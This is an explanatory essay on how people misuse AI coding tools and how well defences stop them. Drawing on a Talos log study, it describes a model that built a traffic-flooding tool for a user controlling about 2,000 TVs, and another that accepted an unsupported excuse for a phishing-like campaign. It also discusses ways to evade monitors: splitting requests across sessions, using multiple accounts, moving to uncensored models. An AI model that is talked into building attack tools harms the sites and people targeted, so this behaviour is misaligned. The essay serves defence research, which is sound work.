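Most people who misuse chatbots may not need attacks as elaborate as those in the tests. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco's security research group Talos analysed prompt logs that malicious users of AI coding tools left on their computers, and found no sophisticated encoding. Users often claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described their work as a security exercise. Some split a project over several sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose.

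One user, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, asked for a tool that floods websites with traffic, saying it was for testing a home network. The model objected more and more as the real purpose became clear, but it had already written the basic tool. A monitor that halts an answer too late has the same problem, because the user keeps what was already supplied.

In another case, a model warned that a mass email campaign was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up for the service. The user replied that the recipients were former members, and the model accepted this without evidence, even though the dataset names suggested otherwise.

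Talos's logs can't show how often models refuse such users, because they cover only people who left traces, and anyone who gave up after a refusal probably left fewer. The logs do suggest that tests built around gibberish suffixes and nested fiction miss a common form of misuse.

Defences that look for disguised requests have little to detect in these prompts. A guard model or probe may also correctly classify the text as harmless, since testing one's own network is legitimate. The harm depends on whether the user's claim is true, which can't be determined from the text. Checking who the user is would help more, and OpenAI plans to reserve its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.

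### Whether imperfect defences are worth having

*The Attacker Moves Second* applies the standards of computer security, under which a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works and has large resources. A defence that fails after a day of attack from a GPU cluster doesn't meet those standards. The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

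Defences that eventually fail may still be useful because they delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute expects building a model with any given ability to keep getting cheaper, so someone will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Protecting the most capable models until then gives defenders time to use the same ability and prepare for misuse. OpenAI adds that serious harm usually requires several steps to succeed, so a jailbreak that works at one step may not be enough.

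Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice an attacker. If an attack takes 100 attempts and the system has a 5% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 99.4%. A provider could wait for three flags before acting and still catch the attacker about 88% of the time. If the system wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, only about 0.002% of harmless users who sent 100 requests would reach three flags.

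These figures apply when flags are independent and the attacker uses a single account. A biologist who regularly asks about pathogens would collect flags much faster than an average user. An attacker can spread attempts over several accounts or develop the attack on an open model, where no provider monitors use. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the provider blocks it.

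Attackers can also switch to another model. Talos saw one abandon a model that refused and finish the task with an uncensored one. When many models share an ability, an attacker can use whichever suitable model is easiest to misuse, so making the best-defended one harder to break changes little. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard aims to make the easiest models harder to misuse by asking every developer to withstand attacks that some competitors already stop. Strong safeguards on a single model matter most for abilities that only that model has.
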